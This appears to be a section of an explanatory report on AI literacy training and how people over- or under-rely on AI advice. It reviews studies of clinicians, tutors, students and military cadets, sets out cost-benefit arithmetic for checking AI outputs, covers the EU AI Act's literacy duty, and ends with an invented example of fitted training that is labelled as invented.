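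There is also no strong theoretical reason to expect AI literacy to raise effort overall. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a mathematical model that defines AI literacy as the ability to judge an output's quality and adjust one's effort accordingly. A literate person works harder on bad outputs and less on good ones, so total effort could rise or fall. The trained French pupils showed a somewhat similar pattern, asking more follow-up questions only after incomplete prompts. The Estonian students, who had only read about ChatGPT's faults, took no longer to decide than the others.

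Researchers could test the question directly in a trial by timing how long trained and untrained people work on each output, as well as asking how hard the work felt. If trained people spent more time only on the wrong outputs, the extra effort would be a good sign.

### When a check is worth its cost

The idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit goes back at least to experiments Vasconcelos and colleagues published in 2023. According to the summary in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), people relied on an AI less when verifying its recommendation took less mental effort than solving the task alone. Explanations of the AI's answer reduced overreliance only if they made checking easier or more worthwhile. On this account, overreliance is partly a choice people make because checking takes too much effort, and telling them that AI makes mistakes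 may make checking seem more worthwhile but doesn't make it easier.

A simple version of the calculation says that a check pays when

p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that the check catches the error if there is one, L is the loss that catching it avoids, and C is the cost of the check. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check catches 60% of its errors, and an error that slips through costs half an hour. The check is then worth

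0.10 × 0.60 × 30 = 1.8 minutes

A worker who wants to save time should check an AI answer only when checking takes less than 1.8 minutes. She will sometimes accept a wrong answer, but checking more often would take more time than it saved.

If a course persuades her that the AI is wrong 30% of the time, the limit rises to 5.4 minutes. The course changes her behaviour only for checks that take between 1.8 and 5.4 minutes, because shorter checks were already worthwhile and longer ones still aren't.

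Whether the change does any good depends on how often the AI is really wrong. If a check takes four minutes, she now checks everything, and for 100 answers the result is:

| True error rate | Time spent checking | Time saved by catching errors | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 400 minutes | 540 minutes | 140 minutes gained |
| 10% | 400 minutes | 180 minutes | 220 minutes lost |

The four-minute check saves time only if the AI is wrong more than about 22% of the time. If the true error rate is 30%, the course has corrected a belief that was losing her time. If it is 10%, she was right before the course, and the extra checking wastes over three and a half hours. She behaves the same way in both cases, so an employer who saw only that staff had begun to check more couldn't tell whether the training had worked.

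If a missed error wasted an eight-hour working day instead of half an hour, checking would be worth almost 29 minutes even at the lower error rate.

### How suspicion can turn into rejection

People can also refuse the AI's answer without checking it. Suppose the same worker could do the task herself in eight minutes without error, and that a check takes five minutes. Her expected cost for each answer, in minutes, depends on how often she believes the AI is wrong:

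| Believed error rate | Accept without checking | Check | Ignore the AI and do the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| 30% | 9.0 | 8.6 | 8.0 |

The total for checking includes the errors that the check misses. At an error rate of 10%, her best choice is to accept the answer. At 30%, checking is better than accepting, but doing the task herself is better still. A lesson that raised her estimate from 10% to 30% would therefore make her stop using the AI for this task, and she would lose its right answers along with the wrong ones. This is general caution, and she can develop it without disliking the AI or misunderstanding the lesson. If the true error rate is still 10%, she loses five minutes each time she does the task herself.

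A lesson that helps her find the likely errors avoids this. Suppose again that a check takes four minutes and that 10 of 100 answers are wrong. She has learned to recognise a group of 20 answers of which 42% are wrong, compared with 2% of the other 80. Her estimate of the overall error rate hasn't changed, but checking only those 20 takes 80 minutes and saves about 151, which leaves her 71 minutes ahead. Checking all 100 would have left her 220 minutes behind, because each check of the 80 safer answers saves only about 20 seconds on average.

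Teaching people *how* to check can help too. If she learned to catch 90% of errors instead of 60%, the limit at a 10% error rate would rise from 1.8 to 2.7 minutes, this time because each check really would be worth more. A quicker way to check would help even if her beliefs didn't change. For someone who can't judge the subject at all, q is close to zero, and checking isn't worthwhile however suspicious they are. That person should ask someone who knows the subject, or not use the AI for that task.

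### Where the calculation falls short

Some recent evidence suggests that people roughly weigh the effort of checking AI against the benefit. In interviews reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked AI agents less when the stakes were low, time was short or they had confidence in the AI. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), about an AI system for reviewing research literature, found that people were more willing to accept unchecked output when they expected the system to save them more time (a correlation of .30, p = .017). Non-researchers trusted the system somewhat more often than researchers did, but the paper treats that difference only as a hypothesis.

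However, people don't know the true error rate, and everyday use can mislead them about it. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw less point in checking after the AI had succeeded repeatedly. An AI that is wrong 10% of the time has a 35% chance of getting ten answers in a row right, so many users will soon have seen such a run. Someone who concludes that the AI is wrong only 3% of the time will think a check is worth about half a minute, when it is worth almost two. Training could correct this misjudgment, but so can an unexpected failure. One participant said that an invented article "snapped me out of it".

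In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the cost-benefit account would predict. But they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the precision of their own judgement. This is a reason to interpret Lee and colleagues' finding about self-confidence carefully, since the people who question an AI most may not be the ones who are right most often.

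The person who does the checking often doesn't bear the loss from an error, either. If the sales representative sends a client something false, his company may lose more than he does, but he alone faces the consequences of a missed quota. Skipping the check may therefore be in his interest even when it's bad for the company. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, ask whether AI can lower the quality of people's work by making it easier to produce, and this conflict of interest is one way it could. A course can't remove the conflict, but a manager can by allowing time for checks.

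The formula also leaves out a harm and a benefit of checking. Checks can lead people to reject right answers. If a check did so 5% of the time and each case wasted ten minutes, the 1.8-minute limit would fall to about 1.35. Checking also gives people practice. Lee and colleagues warn that people who check only when the stakes are high may lose the skill they need then, a worry about automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised in 1983. A check that takes a minute more than it saves might still be worthwhile for a trainee, but not for an expert.

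### People who challenge the AI

Business News This Week reports on a study by Sarah Baldeo, a doctoral candidate at Middlesex University, in which 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada used commercial AI programs for ten simulated work tasks, such as planning with incomplete information. Afterwards, 58% agreed that the AI "did most of the thinking", and these people reported less confidence in their own reasoning. People who changed, challenged or rejected the AI's suggestions reported more confidence and a stronger sense that the work was their own.

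Baldeo concludes that the problem is passive acceptance, not AI use. But her findings are correlational, and the causation may well run the other way, because people who already trust their own reasoning are probably more willing to challenge an AI. In Lee and colleagues' survey, people with more confidence in their own ability reported more critical thinking, which is consistent with either direction.

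The result concerns confidence, not literacy or time spent checking. More confidence doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, since people using ChatGPT overestimated their scores, and someone who rejects a correct suggestion can feel ownership of a worse plan. The sample may also be unusual. According to AfroTech's *Study Finds More Reliance on GenAI Is Linked to Lower Confidence*, Baldeo recruited working adults through professional networks, online forums, LinkedIn and direct invitations to reach people who already used AI in their jobs. She may also have a commercial interest, as she is chief executive of ID Quotient (2026), an advisory firm that issued a press release about the study.

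### Students with more experience of AI

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, found no sign that people learn from experience when to check AI's output, so experienced users may still need training. Among 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities, those who used AI more in their coursework reported less reflection (a standardised coefficient of −0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less need to understand the material (−0.21). Students who trusted AI more also used it more (0.64).

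The researchers then split the students into two halves, one with more experience of AI and one with less. None of the links differed significantly between the halves, so experience did not seem to protect students who used AI a lot. However, the students reported their own experience, which is not the same as AI literacy, and a moderate difference is easy to miss when a sample of this size is split in half.

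The survey took place at one point in time, between April and June 2025, so it can't rule out that students who care less about understanding their coursework hand more of it to AI. It asked about general study habits and didn't time students' work or test whether they caught the AI's mistakes. Some of the published statistics also contain errors. The confidence interval for the link between use and need for understanding runs from 0.09 to 0.34, although the coefficient is negative. That may be a missing minus sign, but the interval for the indirect link between trust and reflection runs from −0.54 to −0.45 and doesn't contain the estimate of −0.39.

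Students who were more confident with computers used AI more and, through that use, reported less critical thinking. Lee and colleagues' result for self-confidence seems to be the opposite because their survey asked about confidence in the task itself, not confidence with computers. People who are good at a task can more easily see what the AI got wrong, whereas skill with technology makes it easier to hand the task over. A course that mainly makes people comfortable with AI tools might therefore increase their use of AI without making them check it more.

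Choudhuri and colleagues doubt that awareness of AI's faults is enough to make students check its work, because delegating saves time immediately and rarely causes them problems soon afterward. They suggest changing the consequences of delegating. For example, students could write code with AI and then have to debug and adapt it in a supervised session without AI. Students who had accepted the code without reading it would face the consequences in that session. The survey didn't test this idea, but it would make checking worthwhile for students however often they believed the AI was wrong.

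## Fitting training to what people already know

Someone who believes whatever a chatbot tells her needs to learn something different from someone who ignores it. The lessons in Estonia, France and Pakistan treated every student alike, and so would Choudhuri and colleagues' suggestion that students should have to debug code they wrote with AI. Several researchers have instead proposed fitting lessons to what people already know.

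It probably makes more sense to fit a lesson to the mistakes a person makes, which a test can reveal, than to how much the person knows about AI. In the largest experiment on the question, people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers on its advice only about five percentage points more often than people with the least background.

### A curve across nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The survey dates from 2022, before chatbots became common.

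Participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden planes. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn scored people's "AI background" from 0 to 1, based on two quiz questions about AI, how much they had heard or read about it, and their experience with programming and AI products. They expected people with middling scores to rely on AI most, because those people know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect.

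| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Having heard or read about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Quiz knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

The figures are the predicted chances that a person switched her answer after advice from the AI. They show a shallow curve. Skill at the task mattered at least as much. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for people who got every round right.

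The fall on the right-hand side is also less certain than the table suggests. In the fitted model, a background score of *b* changes the log-odds of switching by

1.289*b* − 1.547*b*²

This gives 16% only for a score of 1, and nobody scored above about 0.9. For a score of 0.86, the highest in the summary statistics, it gives about 19%, nearly the same as for people with no background. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the high end of the knowledge curve is based on very few people.

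A bigger problem is that the switching rate counts both corrected mistakes and new ones. A result in the appendix comes closer to measuring discrimination. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. That is encouraging, but the share also depends on how often people's initial answers were wrong, since only those people could switch to the right answer.

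### How one lesson could push people in opposite directions

If the curve holds, teaching people about AI will make some of them rely on it more and others less. According to the model, if a lesson raised everyone's score by 0.2, a person who started at 0.1 would go from switching 21.9% of the time to 24.3%, and a person who started at 0.5 would go from 24.4% to 22.4%.

Whether either change does any good depends on how often the AI is right.

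A teacher would also have to know the score at which the curve peaks, and the study provides two estimates. The raw averages peak at about 0.22, near the middle of the sample. The fitted model peaks at about 0.42, and more than three-quarters of the sample scored lower than that. A person who scored 0.3 would therefore be past the peak in the raw averages but short of it in the fitted model.

Horowitz and Kahn taught nobody about AI, so they couldn't test whether a lesson would move people along the curve at all.

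### A newer test with military cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aeroplane task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where all students learn something about AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The cadets scored higher than the public on AI background (0.41 against 0.25) and overrelied less. In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets had a predicted 8.3% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, but these appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right.

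It is unclear whether the cadets' resistance to wrong advice came with more underreliance. Kahn and colleagues report almost equal "algorithm aversion", 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice did not make them readier to accept right advice. But the counts behind these figures seem to include rounds in which the AI gave the same answer as the person. The public had AI advice in 45% of rounds, or about 1,580 easier rounds, and the analysis covers 1,592. An analysis limited to disagreements would have covered far fewer. So a cadet who correctly identified a plane, saw that the AI agreed and kept her answer would apparently count as averse to algorithms.

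The comparison doesn't show that lessons about AI protected the cadets, either, because the cadets also had military training, took the survey three years later, and did much better in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%). Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the training was responsible. Once they accounted for whether someone was a cadet, AI background wasn't reliably linked to following wrong advice. But they tested only for a straight-line relationship, so this result neither confirms nor rules out the earlier curve.

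Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and 4.6% when they read that it was still in testing, while the public hardly reacted to the difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. It would be a good habit in real life, but it didn't help here because the researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice separately from the description.

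### People who know AI and people who know the task

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, found a much larger difference than Horowitz and Kahn did. They asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients, usually with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning system. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar.

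This was not obviously good judgement, because a clinician who accepted every recommendation would have done far better than her colleagues. A panel of experts judged two-thirds of the recommendations right, and the system scored 0.67 on its own, compared with 0.36 for the clinicians without it. Clinicians with more familiarity were also less accurate (a correlation of −.19) and more confident (.13).

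But 5% is suspiciously low. There were 24 antidepressants on the experts' list, so a person picking at random would have matched the recommendation about 4% of the time. A good psychiatrist should match it more often even without seeing it, because it was usually right. The researchers recruited through social media and paid each participant with a $20 gift card. Some of the 45 people who claimed extreme familiarity may have clicked through without reading. That would also explain why people who claimed more familiarity rated the recommendations as more useful while hardly using them. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that efforts to build the right level of trust should be tailored to clinicians' familiarity with machine learning, but this result is a poor basis for deciding how to tailor them.

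Knowing the subject can also make people resist advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 advised them and was right 80% of the time. The figures below are averages across the four versions of the task with AI advice, and all columns after the first are calculated from the published results.

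| | Wrong advice accepted, label only | Wrong advice accepted, all versions | Right advice rejected | Discrimination (d') | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 66% | 70% | 18% | 0.40 | −0.71 |
| Online workers | 76% | 80% | 11% | 0.41 | −1.03 |

The tutors were more cautious than the online workers but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Because the AI was usually right, their caution made them less accurate. With its help, they made the right decision about 72% of the time, compared with about 76% for the online workers. Without AI, the two groups did about equally well. On the questions where the AI's advice was wrong, both groups answered just over half incorrectly without seeing it, so much of the wrong advice they "accepted" matched mistakes they would have made anyway.

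Chen and colleagues studied people who knew about tutoring but not about AI. A lesson on how language models invent facts would do little to help these tutors, and might make them reject good advice even more often. They would need evidence that the AI was often right when they disagreed with it.

### The proposal to match lessons to knowledge

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend that education about AI should ideally suit what users already know, hold their attention and reach a broad public. They suggest correcting particular misconceptions, such as the belief that a model's explanation shows how it reached its answer, and replacing benchmark scores, which mean little to most people, with plain summaries of how well a model does at different tasks. They present no experiment showing that lessons matched to users' knowledge work better than a standard lesson.

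The best support for fitting training to what people already know comes from He and colleagues' tutorial, which helped people who overestimated their own ability but may have hurt those who underestimated it. However, the two groups differed in how they judged themselves, not in how much they knew about AI.

To test matching properly, researchers could first measure how often each person accepts wrong advice and rejects right advice. They would then randomly assign each person one of two lessons, one to reduce overreliance and the other to reduce underreliance. If matching works, each lesson should help the people it suits more than it helps the others.

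Ibrahim and colleagues also expect teaching to have diminishing returns if the systems encourage overreliance. A confident tone will keep persuading people long after they have been taught to ignore it.

### Teaching where a particular AI fails

Another approach is to teach people about the system in front of them instead of AI in general. In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues described such a method, which they call onboarding. A program searches past cases for groups in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group in plain words, and new users learn the descriptions through examples. In user studies on recognising objects in images and answering questions, the researchers found that onboarding could make people and AI more accurate together.

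Onboarding gives people specific warnings, but it can also tell them when to trust the AI more. The same material might therefore help enthusiasts learn which answers to check and sceptics learn which ones they have been rejecting for no good reason. To confirm this, a trial would have to count both the wrong answers people accept and the correct answers they reject.

The method suits a system that does one job, because someone has to collect cases with known answers and find out where people and the AI make mistakes. This is feasible for a program that reads X-rays, but much harder for a chatbot that people use for tasks as different as answering tax questions and writing poems. The lesson can also go out of date when the company replaces the model, because users may keep checking answers that are now reliable and trusting ones that aren't.

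### What European law asks of employers

The European Union's AI Act already directs organisations to consider what their staff know. Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, covers organisations that develop AI systems or use them professionally. It originally required them to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who work with AI on their behalf.

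An amendment proposed in November 2025 would have replaced this duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final text falls between the purely voluntary rule EU governments wanted and the stricter one the European Parliament wanted. The duty now concerns the effort an organisation makes. It is still mandatory but requires no specific outcome, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The change took effect on 27 July 2026.

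Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the old and new wording side by side. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy. In doing so, they must still take account of:

- people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training
- the context in which they will use the AI
- the people on whom they will use it

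A new sentence adds that organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy.

This wording supports fitting training to what staff know, but it doesn't require an employer to test their knowledge or check whether they accept wrong answers. The article also doesn't mention a certificate or a minimum number of hours. The Act defines AI literacy partly as awareness of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms, and a course could raise that awareness while making people reject more good advice. An employer could probably count something like the Estonian text as a measure to support literacy, though giving the same text to a newcomer and a data scientist would fit poorly with the duty to consider their knowledge.

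Much will depend on how officials interpret the duty. Under the amended article, the European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations that include common objectives. Examples showing employers how to measure both overreliance and underreliance would be more useful than a list of topics to teach.

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. For those, Kahn and colleagues point to a political declaration that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. The declaration urges states to train personnel on what AI systems can and cannot do, to reduce automation bias.

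### Three learners

An invented example shows how an employer might do this. A council's benefits office gives its staff a chatbot that answers questions about the rules. It is right 90% of the time, and most of its mistakes concern rules that changed this year. Three people are about to start using it:

- Amira is new to AI and finds the chatbot marvellous.
- Daniel has used chatbots every day for two years and considers himself good at it.
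- Ruth has advised people on benefits for twenty years and thinks the chatbot is a nuisance.

Before any lesson, each person answers 40 questions alone, then judges the chatbot's answers to them, 20 of which are right and 20 wrong. Some of the right answers concern new rules and some of the wrong ones concern old rules, so nobody can do well by rejecting every answer about new rules. After the lesson, they take a second test of the same kind with different questions.

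**Amira's lesson** explains that the chatbot learned from older text and may not know about recent changes. She practises looking up new rules on the official website and finds out after each question whether she was right. Half of the chatbot's answers in the practice questions are correct, so she also sees it succeed.

Daniel already knows that chatbots make mistakes, so his lesson leaves out the explanation. He guesses how many of the chatbot's wrong answers he caught in the first test, sees the true number, and works through the ones he missed.

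In her lesson, Ruth compares her own answers and the chatbot's with the final decisions in closed cases, and sees which kinds of question the chatbot answered at least as well as she did.

The office could instead send everyone the same warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. The invented results below show how many of the 20 wrong answers each person accepts, and then how many of the 20 right answers they reject.

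| | First test | After the same warning for everyone | After a fitted lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 12 and 3 | 9 and 6 | 6 and 3 |
| Daniel | 12 and 2 | 12 and 2 | 7 and 2 |
| Ruth | 4 and 10 | 2 and 14 | 4 and 4 |

The warning makes Amira more cautious in general, teaches Daniel nothing new, and gives Ruth another reason to ignore the chatbot. At the real error rate of 10%, Ruth would handle 53 out of 100 answers appropriately before any lesson, 36 after the warning and 80 after her own lesson. Rejecting a right answer does Ruth less harm than it does Amira, because Ruth can usually work out the answer herself.

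Some parts of this example have better support than others:

| | What rests on evidence | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Amira | People who know less about AI are usually keener on it, partly out of awe. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, feedback together with pay improved discrimination. | That she accepts more wrong answers than most. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with the least background switched slightly less than those in the middle. |
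| Daniel | People who rated their AI literacy higher judged their own scores with ChatGPT less accurately. He and colleagues' tutorial helped people who overestimated themselves. | That seeing the errors he missed will make him check more at work. |
| Ruth | Chen and colleagues' tutors rejected more right advice than online workers did, and were no better at telling right from wrong. | That she will trust the chatbot more after seeing its record, and only on the questions where it deserves it. |

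The first test matters more than the descriptions of the three people. Another beginner might be too nervous to use the chatbot at all and need a lesson closer to Ruth's than to Amira's. An office that sorted staff by a questionnaire about AI would miss this, and if it relied on self-ratings, it would probably excuse Daniel from training.

Forty answers are enough to tell Ruth, who rejects ten of the right ones, from Daniel, who rejects two, but if one person goes from accepting twelve wrong answers to accepting nine, that could easily be luck. To judge whether the lessons work, the office would have to pool many employees' results and compare them with those of colleagues still waiting for their lesson.
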